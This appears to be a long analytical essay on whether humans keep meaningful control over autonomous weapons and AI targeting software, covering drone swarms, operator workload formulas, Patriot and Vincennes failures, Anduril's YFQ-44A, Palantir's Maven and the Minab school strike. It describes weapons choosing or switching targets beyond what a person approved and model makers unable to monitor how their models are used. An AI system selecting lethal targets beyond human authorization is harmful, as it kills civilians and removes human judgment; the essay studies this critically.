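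A tank moving at 30 km/h can be up to 10 km from its last known position after 20 minutes, which makes the search area a circle of about 310 square kilometers. If the swarm needs ten more minutes to get there, the area grows to about 710 square kilometers. It may contain tanks from another unit, wrecks from an earlier battle or friendly tanks of the same model. Software can't determine from a tank's type alone whether it belonged to the original formation.

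One argument for letting the swarm continue is that the commander wanted to destroy those tanks, and they are still enemy tanks after they leave the road. A pilot sent to attack the column would probably chase them too. If scattering always canceled the approval, an enemy could defeat the swarm by spreading out and jamming its radio.

The comparison with a pilot is incomplete because a pilot who finds one of the tanks beside a farmhouse can reconsider the strike. The brigade commander weighed the danger to civilians when the tanks were together, perhaps on an empty road, but nobody has weighed the danger to people at the farmhouse. According to Tan, searching for the separate tanks would arguably break the chain of human judgment behind the original order, even if the drones stayed inside their assigned area.

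If a reconnaissance drone followed each tank from the road to its hiding place, the approval still refers to identifiable vehicles, although their surroundings may have changed. If nobody followed them, the swarm is looking for anything that resembles a tank within a large area. An order to attack on that basis may be lawful and sensible, but it differs from "destroy that column", and the commander should have to give it knowingly.

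Palladyne AI's sponsored article in Breaking Defense describes a drone that reports a newly identified target and asks its operator whether to strike or only observe. If the drones in Tan's swarm did the same, a person would decide about each tank instead of relying on one earlier approval. This requires a working radio link and enough people to answer, which an army may not have when dozens of drones arrive at once.

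Tan also considers it unclear whether the commander would be responsible if the swarm broke the laws of war while hunting the scattered tanks. A commander who knew that the drones would search for individual tanks has at least accepted that risk, but one who expected them to attack only an intact column might reasonably blame whoever wrote the manual. The manufacturer therefore needs to describe what the software does when a group of targets breaks up, and armies need to test it.

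### Whether limits on area, time and type are real control

A vendor can reasonably defend broad approvals by pointing to the limits around them. Militaries already use such limits. An artillery commander may order fire on a grove of trees without seeing each soldier in it, and a submarine captain may have orders to attack enemy warships only within a patrol zone. In both cases, the person who sets the limits judges what is likely to be inside them.

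Unlike a supervisor's veto, limits programmed into a weapon can work without a radio. A drone programmed to stop searching after ten minutes can do so even when heavy jamming prevents an operator from calling it off. Engineers can test the limits before a war, and investigators can compare them with the flight record afterward. In some settings, limits may protect civilians better than a tired operator with a few seconds to study a blurry picture. For example, a ten-minute search for warships in a patch of sea that the navy knows to be free of other shipping leaves little room for a disastrous choice of target.

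The same wording is a much weaker safeguard in a town. A three-hour search for "military trucks" across several districts is also limited by area, time and target type, but civilian trucks may look similar and people will move around during the search. The limits reduce the number of things the weapon might strike by mistake, but they don't ensure that anyone has considered the people near the object it eventually selects.

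According to Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026), which cites The New York Times, Ukrainian investigators examined the wreckage of several drones and believe they can prove that Russia lets AI choose the final target. This evidence comes from one side in the war. One of the drones was trying to reach a gas station in Zaporizhzhia on July 6 when it hit a wall, and the debris killed three civilians. Limiting that drone to gas stations in one district would not have protected the people near the wall.

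An area limit also depends on navigation. If jamming shifts a drone's estimate of its position by 500 meters, the software will enforce the boundary 500 meters from where the commander drew it. An area that was safe to approve because it ended at the edge of a village may then include the first few streets.

Limits on area, time and type are a real form of control, and a firm that offers them has a fair claim to say that people decide how its weapon may be used. But it shouldn't describe them as human approval of each target. For a reader to judge how much control they provide, the firm would need to disclose:

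- the broadest approval the software accepts, and whether the buyer can widen it
- which objects count as each target type, and how often the software confuses them with civilian objects in conditions like those where the buyer will use it
- the largest area and longest search time an operator can set, and how large the navigation error can become under jamming
- whether the weapon can switch to another target after approval, and what scoring rule it uses
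- what happens when a group scatters, when time runs out or when the weapon finds nothing

Some of this information is sensitive, because an enemy who knew the scoring rule could build decoys to exploit it. A firm could give the exact rule and error rates to buyers and government reviewers in confidence. It could still say publicly whether a person approves each object, a known group of objects, or only the conditions for a search, because that would do little to help an enemy build decoys.

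## Whether one person can supervise many weapons

In May 2023 Anduril launched Lattice for Mission Autonomy, software for running groups of drones and other uncrewed machines. Defence Leaders' *Anduril Launches Software to Manage Teams of Autonomous Systems* relays the firm's promise of teams of low-cost systems "under the command of a single human operator". An operator who could watch one drone's picture for its whole flight has to divide that attention when running twenty, so a firm can keep its promise of human control while the operator has very little control over each strike.

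### What firms claim about teams and swarms

Anduril's chief executive, Brian Schimpf, saw "no technology limitations" and thought one operator could control hundreds of systems, according to Breaking Defense's *Anduril's new tech could allow single operator to control 'hundreds' of autonomous systems* (2023). Chris Brose, the firm's chief strategy officer, complained that existing American drone units had "way too many people inside" and "way too many loops" to compete with China, which has four times America's population.

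Vendors rarely describe loops as a cost to be cut. Brose may have meant mostly the people who fly and maintain drones, since he was talking about whole units. But Schimpf described flying as the easy part to automate. He next wanted to turn human pilots' training and tactics into software, and those cover much more than steering.

Public demonstrations have involved fewer than "hundreds" of weapons. ASDNews' *DIU Selects Anduril to Enable Collaborative Autonomy* (2024) reports that at an exercise called EDGE23, a single soldier used Lattice to manage "multiple" uncrewed aircraft that found, identified and destroyed a surface-to-air missile site. Lockheed Martin's *Autonomous Technology in Uncrewed Systems* describes a flight test in which someone in one aircraft used a tablet to command two stand-ins for combat drones. The two launched, patrolled, engaged virtual threats and returned "all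 under autonomous control". Another American firm, Shield AI, offers its Hivemind software for what the Lieber Institute's legal commentary *Compliance by Design I* (2026) calls "read-and-react swarming".

The word "swarm" is used loosely. Drone Wars UK's *The Strategic Defence Review and Drone Warfare*, a briefing from a campaign group, warns that a true swarm, in which the drones fly themselves and communicate with each other, is very different from a group of drones that happen to be in the air at the same time. An operator supervising twenty separate drones receives twenty streams of questions. A true swarm could send fewer questions, but only because its software would make decisions otherwise left to the operator, such as which drone inspects which vehicle.

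### What supervision requires

To stop a bad strike, a supervisor has to notice that something is wrong, understand it, decide what to do, and get a command to the weapon before impact. An HX-2 covers its last 900 meters in about 15 seconds. Suppose its operator is looking at another drone when a bus pulls up beside the target. If the operator takes five seconds to notice, six to work out which drone and road are involved, and three to decide, about one second is left, and a drone that needs two seconds to turn away will still hit the target.

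An operator already watching that drone might have saved most of the first 11 seconds. Faster radios and a bigger stop button wouldn't have helped much.

Hobbs and Li's definition of a human in the loop requires events to move slowly enough for the person to know the state of the system and evaluate the action it recommends. By that standard, an operator who approves every strike but has no time to look at most of them is not in the loop, though a vendor using the ordinary definition could still say the operator is.

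### A simple estimate of the load

The demand on a supervisor depends on the number of weapons (*N*), the seconds a proper judgment takes (*s*), and the average number of seconds between decisions from each weapon (*T*):

load = N × s / T

If one operator supervises 20 drones, each drone needs a decision every 300 seconds, and each decision takes 30 seconds, the load is 2. Every five minutes, the operator has 20 decisions to make, which need 600 seconds of attention, but only 300 seconds to make them. At most half of the decisions can get the full 30 seconds. If the operator divides the time equally, each gets 15 seconds.

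When one person supervises more drones than they can review, what happens to the rest depends on the kind of loop. With a human in the loop, the unanswered drones circle and wait, which slows the army down and tempts the supervisor to approve strikes faster. If the human is on the loop, the drones strike anyway, and the results don't show the overload unless somebody counts the strikes that nobody examined.

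The estimate is optimistic about how much one operator can handle, because it allows no time for breaks, radio calls or switching from one picture to another. It also assumes that decisions arrive evenly, but in battle they come in clusters. If all 20 drones reach an enemy column together, the last one waits nine and a half minutes for its turn.

Even random arrivals cause delays well before the load reaches 1. For an operator who takes questions in order and spends the same time on each, the standard result from queueing theory is an average wait of:

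wait = s × load / (2 × (1 − load))

If each judgment takes 30 seconds, a request waits an average of 15 seconds when the operator is busy 50% of the time, 60 seconds at 80% and 135 seconds at 90%. A truck at 30 km/h covers 500 meters in 60 seconds, so the operator would need to see a live picture rather than the one that prompted the request.

A low load doesn't guarantee enough time for any particular strike, either. The imaginary drone with a ten-second countdown would dive before its operator finished a 30-second look, even if it were the only drone in the air.

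### How filtering changes the result

Anduril could fairly object that its software exists to reduce the number of questions. Filtering can make a very large difference, as these invented cases show:

| Case | Drones | Seconds per judgment | Seconds between decisions from each drone | Load | Most decisions that can get a full look |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two wingmen | 2 | 30 | 300 | 0.2 | All |
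| The original example | 20 | 30 | 300 | 2 | Half |
| Software removes four questions in five | 20 | 30 | 1,500 | 0.4 | All |
| The same, but the remaining questions are harder | 20 | 60 | 1,500 | 0.8 | All, with delays |
| Two hundred drones, no filter | 200 | 30 | 300 | 20 | One in 20 |
| Two hundred drones, same filter | 200 | 30 | 1,500 | 4 | One in four |

Software can reduce the number of objects an operator has to judge in two ways, and both have the same effect on workload. It can discard objects as not worth attacking, in which case the army may miss a tank but nobody is killed by mistake. Or it can attack the objects it identifies with high confidence and refer only the doubtful ones to the operator. The operator then no longer makes most of the decisions to strike, and doesn't get to review targets that the software has confidently misidentified. A vendor's claim that "our software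 lets one person manage 20 drones" could describe either design.

Firms can also use other software for some of the monitoring. The Lieber Institute's commentary describes independent monitors in Hivemind that keep the AI within preset limits in real time, and says they follow an industry standard, ASTM F3269-21. The standard's full title, as given by Hobbs and Li, refers to methods to "safely bound flight behavior". Such monitors can free an operator from worrying about collisions, but the title doesn't mention identifying military targets, such as whether a truck on the screen is a military one.

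The phrases "a single human operator" and "hundreds" give the numbers of people and machines. A buyer would still need to know how long a judgment takes and how often each machine requires one.

### What happened to air defense crews

Air defense crews have supervised fast, highly automated weapons for decades, so their experience is the best available guide to what someone operating a team of drones might experience. *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode 2021) summarizes a study by Bode and Tom Watts that catalogued 28 air defense systems and examined well-known failures. They concluded that decades of building and using these systems had gradually reduced meaningful human control in specific situations.

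In *Written Evidence (AIW0014)*, submitted to the British Parliament in 2023, Watts explains that operators went from active controllers to passive supervisors as automation took over. On some occasions they appear to have lost track of the situation and of how the system was making its targeting decisions. Watts blames the speed of the systems, the complexity of their tasks and the demands on the people supervising them. He also concedes that open sources usually can't establish what an operator does in authorizing a strike. The catalogue is therefore stronger evidence of what the machines can do than of how crews routinely behave, and its focus on notable failures biases it toward finding them.

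The clearest cases involve the Patriot missile system. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot crews shot down a British Tornado jet and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) attributes the accidents partly to failures in the system's automated tracking and in the equipment that tells friendly aircraft from enemy aircraft and missiles. It describes a series of human and machine failures that began with an error in an automated decision aid and grew worse because crews, by established practice, defaulted to the automated settings.

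The US government draws a different lesson. *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018), its paper for United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, cites studies of the Patriot accidents as evidence that "operator error" is often the cause. It argues that crews would make fewer such mistakes if they trained better and kept to established procedures.

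These accounts overlap more than they seem to. Training would presumably have helped a crew that trusted the automatic settings too much. But "operator error" is an odd term for a crew following its unit's normal practice after its own equipment gave a wrong identification. Calling it that also blames the buyer's soldiers and leaves out the manufacturer's display and defaults. If Watts is right that passive supervision itself erodes awareness, even a better-trained crew would lose some awareness because of how the job is designed.

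An earlier disaster supports the opposite conclusion. In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. *What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) says that the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, trusted their own identification instead. Psychologists call this algorithm aversion, the rejection of a machine's advice despite good reason to trust it. On this account, more human control would not have saved the airliner, because the crew already had control and used it badly.

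### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough checking, matters more as an operator's workload rises. An operator with 15 seconds instead of 30 has less time to check and is more likely to rely on the software's label, which is already on the screen. Hobbs and Li note that operators may rely on automation more when their workload overwhelms them.

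Horowitz and Kahn tested automation bias in 9,000 adults from nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants identified airplanes with the help of a decision aid, which the researchers described as either a human or an AI, and as more or less competent. People who knew least about AI tended slightly to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and the bias leveled off among those who knew the most. The difficulty of the task and the description of the aid also affected the answers.

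In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues ran the experiment with 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point and compared them with 702 similar members of the public from the earlier study. Each person identified a target, received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The design is good because it shows who abandons a correct answer on bad advice and who ignores good advice. The cadets were less prone to both errors and trusted the algorithm more appropriately.

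This is evidence against the assumption that soldiers will simply do what the computer recommends, but it is limited. Of the 529 cadets invited, 236 volunteered, and the survey took a median of 12 minutes. Kahn and colleagues say they can't prove that military training caused the difference. A short survey also can't reproduce the fifth hour of a shift with 20 drones, which would test a vendor's claim about a single operator.

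Better software may make the problem worse. Kahn and colleagues quote a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with consistently very accurate aids than with aids whose accuracy varied. The 20 drones in the example send the operator 240 questions an hour. If the software is right 99% of the time, an operator who approves everything will seem to perform very well but let through two or three mistakes an hour. To catch them, the operator has to stay suspicious through about 100 correct recommendations for each wrong one.

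The US government's 2018 paper accepts the point in principle, stating that an operator who is "only reflexively pressing a button" to approve recommended strikes exercises little if any judgment, even with full control over every part of the weapon. Many of the brochures cite the government's "human judgment" standard, so their claims can be checked against this statement. The same paragraph of the paper adds that automation can also improve judgment by freeing the operator's attention, as Anduril argues for the Bolt-M. Both effects are plausible, and which is stronger probably depends on whether the army uses the time saved to examine each target more carefully or to give the operator more drones.

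Some of the decisions that the load formula counts as getting a full look will still be wrong. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) recalls leading a US Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan in 2009. Radio intercepts, snipers and a machine-gun team all seemed to confirm the enemy's position, so he authorized fire, which hit the wrong location and wounded two Rangers. Ramos thinks AI that flagged contradictions between his sources might have changed the outcome, though he opposes letting a machine make the decision.

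### What "semi-autonomous" means for the YFQ-44A

The YFQ-44A, also called Fury, is an uncrewed jet that Anduril builds for the US Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) program. The Air Force wants at least 1,000 such "drone wingmen" to fly alongside crewed fighters. Anduril and the Air Force both call the YFQ-44A semi-autonomous.

Anduril has used the term "semi-autonomous" to describe how its drone wingman flies. In *Anduril nears first drone wingman flight, promises early autonomy* (Losey, 2025), Anduril vice president Diem Salmon explained before the first flight that the company wanted the aircraft to be semi-autonomous from takeoff to landing. It already taxied that way. Someone pushed a button, and the aircraft went to its assigned points and came back. "There is no stick and throttle," Salmon said, though people on the ground would oversee the flight. General Atomics had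 a remote pilot fly the first flight of its rival YFQ-42A to gather better data.

Anduril is describing how the aircraft moves, not how it uses weapons. An aircraft that taxis by itself could still need a pilot's permission to fire each missile, and one that a pilot steers by hand could carry missiles that choose their own targets. Directive 3000.09 uses "semi-autonomous" for a weapon that engages only targets an operator has selected, so a reader who knows the directive may mistake Anduril's description of the takeoff for a promise that an operator will select the targets.

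The best public document on release authority comes from the Air Force. On July 15, 2026, the service announced that a YFQ-44A had fired an AIM-120 missile for the first time, at a digital target over the Mojave Desert. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program* states that these aircraft "will not autonomously employ weapons" and that the decision to release a weapon stays "exclusively with a human operator", who keeps command of the aircraft at all times. *YFQ-44A CCA Fires AIM-120 AMRAAM for the First Time* (D'Urso, 2026) notes that the service had made this commitment before.

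The same release quotes General Dale White, who manages the Pentagon's most critical weapon programs, as saying the tests confirm that the aircraft can "execute the weapon employment sequence autonomously within pilot-defined parameters". This most likely means that a pilot orders the shot and the aircraft handles the steps that follow, such as maneuvering into position and launching. But the parameters could be narrow, such as "shoot down that bomber once it is within range", or broad, such as "shoot down any bomber that enters this airspace in the next 20 minutes". The broad version would be hard to reconcile with the Air Force's promise, unless officials count setting the parameters as the decision to release a weapon.

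The YFQ-44A live-fire test can't settle whether one person can supervise many weapons. Stassis (2026), in *Air Force completes first-ever CCA live-fire test with Anduril YFQ-44A*, reports that the missile was inert and that Anduril called the event an "end-to-end, beyond-line-of-sight strike" against a simulated target. Neither Anduril's phrase nor the Air Force's announcement specifies who picked the target, though "end-to-end" could suggest that the aircraft did everything. The announcement mentions earlier checks that the aircraft precisely carried out operator commands sent over a data link, but it doesn't explain what "at all times" means if that link fails.

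The Lieber Institute's commentary describes Lattice on the YFQ-44A as a "human-on-the-loop architecture" in which the AI "only proposes actions" and doesn't independently authorize or execute lethal force. But if a person has to approve each proposal, the human is in the loop by the usual definition. The distinction matters when estimating a pilot's workload, because an overworked pilot who must approve each shot will miss some, whereas if the system fires unless the pilot intervenes, some shots will go unexamined.

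Tests of the pilot's role have started small. Stassis (2026) reports in *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight* that a fighter pilot acting as an airborne "quarterback" gave high-level directives to one of Anduril's aircraft in October. General Atomics' YFQ-42A then fired an AIM-120 from its internal weapons bay at a digital target, according to Stassis (2026) in *YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire air-to-air munition*.

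A fighter pilot can supervise wingmen only part of the time. If two wingmen each need a 30-second judgment every 300 seconds, the load is only 0.2 for someone with nothing else to do. If flying and fighting leave the pilot a quarter of the time for wingmen, the load rises to 0.8, and the average wait becomes far longer than one would expect from the wingmen's demands alone.

### When a human check is too slow

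When a weapon must respond to an attack within seconds, requiring a human check can kill the people the check is meant to protect. The US government argues in its paper that Phalanx, Aegis and Patriot can strike incoming projectiles much faster and more accurately than a human gunner. According to Watts, Phalanx can reportedly track up to six targets at once. Suppose six missiles are 15 seconds from a ship and a sailor needs five seconds to approve each shot. The sailor has time to approve only three shots, and the gun may stop fewer than three missiles because it also needs time to fire.

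A similar case from aviation, without weapons, is the US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, which takes control of an F-16 that is about to hit the ground and returns it once the danger has passed. Hobbs and Li credit it with saving 13 pilots. It acts without the pilot's permission because the pilot may be disoriented or unconscious. Its engineers also set it to act later than a pilot in control would, so that it rarely interferes with one.

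The argument is strong when almost everything the weapon can hit is a threat. Ramos, who wants people to keep the lethal decision in ground combat, allows that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude, on the open ocean and in structured airspace, where little can confuse the sensors. The Patriot cases show the danger when other targets are present. In 2003, friendly jets as well as enemy missiles were in the sky over Iraq, and the quick response killed three airmen.

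The time pressure that justifies Phalanx's automation is a poor argument for automating attack. A drone hunting tanks can usually circle while its operator works through the queue. The tank may escape or the enemy may shoot the drone down during the wait, but the army normally loses a target or a cheap aircraft rather than a ship and its crew. A firm that cites Phalanx to defend having a single operator for 20 attack drones would have to show that its customers have equally little time.

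## Targeting software and the claim that a person makes the final decision

A drone operator usually sees the target before approving a strike. An officer who approves a cruise missile strike on a distant building may see only a map, a file and a recommendation, and software may have assembled all three. The software's maker can truthfully say that the officer makes the final decision, but the software has already influenced which buildings the officer considers and what the officer knows about them.

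The best-known targeting software is the Maven Smart System, which the American data firm Palantir builds for the Pentagon. The US military used it heavily in the war on Iran that began on February 28, 2026.

### From sensor data to a proposed strike

CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* uses Pentagon demonstrations, Palantir documents and interviews to describe how a user gets from raw data to a strike:

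1. Maven puts feeds from drones, satellites, radars and intelligence reports on one map. In 2024 the version at US Central Command (Centcom), which runs American operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 sources.
2. Computer-vision models search the images and draw a yellow box around each possible target. Analysts review the labels.
3. The user selects a target.
4. The software proposes aircraft or other weapons for the strike and ranks them, using factors such as distance, fuel and time to strike.
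5. The user chooses one, orders the strike from the same screen and watches the result.

Maven can also suggest targets, according to *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026). Large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, summarize documents for Maven's users and can look for patterns across thousands of detections.

Much of the time Maven saves was once spent on clerical work. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first ran the project, estimated that staff used to spend 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analyzing it. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, an Army targeting team of about 20 people matched the performance of a team of more than 2,000 from the 2003 Iraq war.

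CSIS says Maven can speed up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality". That claim may be true, but the figures CSIS gives measure speed and staffing, not mistakes. In Shabibi (2026), *Maven's dawn*, the monitoring group Airwars reports that civilian harm rose when the US military introduced early Maven tools in Somalia, and that it found no evidence that the tools reduced harm. The rise alone doesn't show that the tools were the cause.

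### How the screen shapes the decision

Vision models generally give each detected object a confidence score, and someone has to set the threshold above which the software draws a box around the object. With a high threshold, analysts see few false alarms but miss real targets, while a low one makes them sort through many wrong boxes. An analyst can reject a wrong box but may never notice an object that has none. If engineers trained the model to find missile launchers and not playgrounds, it will outline a launcher in bright yellow but leave the playground next to it unmarked.

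The models also misidentify objects. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data, published in 2024, in which Maven identified about 60% of objects correctly, compared with 84% for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's rate fell below 30%. Those figures are old and have little bearing on a building that has been on a target list for years.

Data the software never receives can matter more than data it mislabels. A report in an unconnected database won't appear on the map, and a user who sees 179 sources in one place may reasonably assume that the map is complete.

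When staff don't have time to check every candidate target, the order of the list affects which ones they check. If they can examine only 400 of 1,000 candidates before an attack, a ranking by military value leads them to check the most valuable targets. They would check the cases most likely to be wrong if the list were instead ranked by doubt, with the oldest records and the sites nearest to homes at the top.

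The evidence shown beside each entry matters too. Suppose one screen describes a building as "command post, high priority, 12 minutes to strike" and another describes the same building as "command post according to a ten-year-old record, new walls since then, no recent image". An officer might well approve the first and question the second, even though both screens have the same approval button.

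Human staff officers have always chosen what goes into a commander's folder, so the problem is not entirely new. But a commander can ask a staff officer where a claim came from and how sure they are. Officers also make different mistakes from one another, whereas a flaw in shared software can affect every target on the list. Steven Feldstein, a former US official at the Carnegie Endowment, similarly warns in O'Connor (2026), *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, that design flaws can easily cause "outsized problems" when software handles so much of the process of turning intelligence into recommendations.

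Targeting software's influence on a person's decision does not count as machine discretion, because it comes before the last human input. A cruise missile that flies to the coordinates an officer approved has almost no discretion. Someone assessing targeting software therefore has to look at what happens before the approval.

### What Palantir says about the human role

Louis Mosley, who runs Palantir's business in Britain and Europe, told the BBC that there is "always a human who makes the ultimate decision". According to NDTV, he called Maven "instrumental" to the American management of the war but insisted that responsibility for using its output must stay with the military. He also said, "That's the current set-up", describing how the military uses Maven today without promising that Palantir will keep it that way.

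Shyam Sankar, the firm's chief technology officer, has emphasized speed more. In March he asked in Fox News' *Palantir executive says AI enabling rapid battlefield planning*, "How do you do 2,000 strikes in 48 hours?" and credited the technology along with the troops. That month he also predicted that people would remember the war as the first large combat operation "really driven" by technology and AI, according to Small Wars Journal's *The First AI-Driven War?* (2026).

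By October, Palantir's Shyam Sankar was playing down AI's role in targeting. Stan (2026) reports in *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI* that he told CBS people jump to the idea of "AI picking the targets" and "that's not what's happening". He described targeting as a process, and said that planning 1,000 strikes for a single day once took 50 people two weeks but now takes one person four hours.

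These statements don't strictly conflict, since AI could set the pace of a war in which people approve every strike. But "picking" a target could mean proposing it or making the final choice, and Sankar's denial is convincing only in the second sense. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* reports that, according to senior US officials, the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify top-priority targets and help choose the weapons.

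By Sankar's planning figures, the old method took four hours of work per strike if each of the 50 planners worked 80 hours over the two weeks. One person planning 1,000 strikes in four hours has about 14 seconds for each. Nobody can check in 14 seconds whether a building is still a barracks, so either other people vet the targets separately or nobody does. Sankar may have meant only the matching of weapons to approved targets, which would make the figure much less alarming.

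In November, TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026) described the firm as focusing on civilian protection. The firm had good reason to do so after what happened on the first day of the war.

### What 1,000 targets a day can prove

US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The rate later settled at 300 to 500 a day, according to Al-Monitor (2026), and the White House counted more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule*, a 2026 commentary in Foreign Policy In Focus, cites a Reuters report that Maven supported almost all of the American strikes.

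A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds, which sounds like proof that nobody was really checking. But several people can review different targets at the same time:

| People reviewing at any moment | Time per target at 1,000 a day | Time per target at 400 a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86 seconds | 3.6 minutes |
| 7 | 10 minutes | 25 minutes |
| 20 | 29 minutes | 72 minutes |

Seven people on duty at all times could give each target ten minutes. With eight-hour shifts, that takes 21 people, a small number for a military that can fly hundreds of sorties a day. Staff can also vet fixed targets before a war starts. Albergotti's sources said that Centcom maintains a target list built over decades, that military lawyers scrutinize it, and that reviewers normally check the targets again in the last 24 to 48 hours.

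The calculation shows that careful review was possible, but not that it took place. It also assumes that reviewers can divide the work evenly. If an analyst, a lawyer and a commander each need ten minutes with every target, 21 people must be working at all times. If a single commander must approve all 1,000 targets, that commander again has only 86 seconds for each, even without sleeping.

Commentators disagree about how much human review strikes receive. Global Security Review's *Why the “First AI War” is Still a Human Struggle* (2026) says it is a misunderstanding to think that people have left the loop or approve strikes in seconds. Feldstein told O'Connor that operators have an "exceedingly small" amount of time to review intelligence. Neither gives a measured review time.

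An article in War Room (2026), an outlet of the US Army War College, predicts that people in very fast systems will cope by bundling decisions and deferring too much to the AI, which leaves at best "an illusion of human control". Records could test that prediction for Maven. The useful ones would show:

- when each reviewer opened a target's file and when they approved it
- which images and reports they looked at, and how old those were
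- how many targets an officer approved at once
- how many recommended targets reviewers rejected, and for what reasons
- how often reviewers caught errors that testers had deliberately planted in a list

The rejection rate is hard to interpret alone. Reviewers who reject one target in 500 might be approving targets without checking them, or the list might contain very few errors. The planted errors would help distinguish these cases, because only careful reviewers would catch them. Maven handles a strike from detection to order in one program, so it could probably log most of the other data automatically.

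Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is less whether a person or a machine decides than "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards". When Al-Monitor covered Maven's performance in the war, the Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on it.

### The Minab school strike

On the first day of the war, Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Counts of the dead vary. O'Connor gives 156 civilians, 120 of them children, and Iranian officials reported 168 deaths.

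The school stood on land that had belonged to a Revolutionary Guard compound. Officials involved in the Pentagon's unreleased review gave Bloomberg the fullest account of how it became a target, which Torpey (2026) summarizes in *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike*. US databases still listed the site as military, although builders had apparently walled the school off from the base and given it separate entrances by 2017. A satellite image from 2018 shows painted walls, a soccer pitch and playground markings. An analyst noticed changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database.

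Staff entered the site into Maven with other candidates, and Maven's output listed it as a recommended target for day one. Some users expected the software to flag old or contradictory records, though it isn't clear why. Centcom's team for preventing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one, and no one on any of the Pentagon's civilian-harm teams reviewed the site before the missiles were launched.

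Albergotti had reported a different explanation in March, when many people were blaming AI. His sources said that human analysts had missed the changes in the satellite images and had not added public information about the school to the database. He thought AI would have been unlikely to make that mistake because a simple internet search could have revealed the school. He also wrote that reviewers would have looked at the target in the two days before the strike, but that describes normal practice and doesn't show that anyone looked at this site.

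These explanations are more compatible than the headlines suggest. People created the error years before Maven processed it, and the same outdated record could have led to the same strike without any AI. But according to Bloomberg's sources, the pace of the first day left less time for extra confirmation, and some staff trusted the software to make a check it didn't make. This resembles automation bias, except that the users were relying on a warning they wrongly expected from the software as well as on its recommendation.

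Palantir told Bloomberg that there is no evidence its software failed, and that it is not responsible for the data in Maven or for spotting gaps in the intelligence. According to Torpey, two people who know the firm's Pentagon contracts agreed that the government is mainly responsible for the quality of the data. If Maven correctly processed a wrong record, Palantir's denial is accurate but limited.

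After the strike, Palantir added functions that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed. These checks have reportedly caught some anomalies. Their addition suggests that Palantir could have built them before the war if someone had asked, though it doesn't prove that the earlier product was defective. Lewis says militaries rarely ask for such features, "so they don't get them".

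As far as anyone has reported, the Minab strike had a human in the loop by every common definition. Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher, told a congressional hearing in September that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control". *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports her saying that people who make the final decision often lack the information, time or ability to challenge a recommendation. At Minab, the lack of information seems to have mattered most. Ten minutes spent checking recent images or Google Maps, where the school appeared, might have saved the children, whereas the same time with the military database would have changed nothing.

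The official inquiry has produced no public findings. Centcom's chief said in May that it was "coming to an end", according to Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026). In July, Stewart and Ali reported that members of Congress had demanded the results be published (*Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, 2026). Officials told Bloomberg in September that the report had been nearly complete for months, and O'Connor found it still unreleased on November 26.

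The administration has not accepted responsibility, although a US official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that the school site had been hit. President Trump blamed Iran in March and later said that nobody would ever be able to say what happened. United Nations investigators found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack, because it had not done everything feasible to verify the target. The Pentagon has not published its review, so most public information about Maven's role comes from unnamed officials, some of whom may want to shift blame to a contractor or away from one.

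### What the AI model makers promised

Maven's language model early in the war was Anthropic's Claude. Shortly before the war, Anthropic refused a Pentagon demand to allow "any lawful use" of Claude and to drop its limits on fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said fully autonomous weapons might be critical to national defense but that today's AI was "simply not reliable enough" to power them, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about autonomous weapons*. The Pentagon then labeled the firm a supply chain risk.

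OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, signed its own agreement with the Pentagon hours later. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, named "human responsibility for the use of force" as one of its most important safety principles. The company ruled out using its technology to direct autonomous weapons and promised human approval of high-stakes decisions "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". That condition limits the promise, because Directive 3000.09 doesn't require a person to approve each strike.

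Neither firm's limit on autonomous weapons would obviously have stopped the use of a language model in planning the Minab strike, because a model that helps staff sort targets, with an officer approving each one, isn't a fully autonomous weapon in the usual sense.

Anthropic and OpenAI probably couldn't check how people used their models' answers, either. Claude ran inside Palantir's product on classified networks, so Anthropic would presumably learn only what Palantir or the Pentagon chose to share. OpenAI planned to use classifiers, programs that scan requests for forbidden uses, but a person familiar with the negotiations told The Verge that these couldn't confirm whether a human had reviewed a decision to attack. A request to rank 40 sites looks the same whether a colonel studies the answer for an hour or approves it at once. Altman reportedly told his staff that OpenAI doesn't "get to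 make operational decisions" about the Pentagon's use of its technology.

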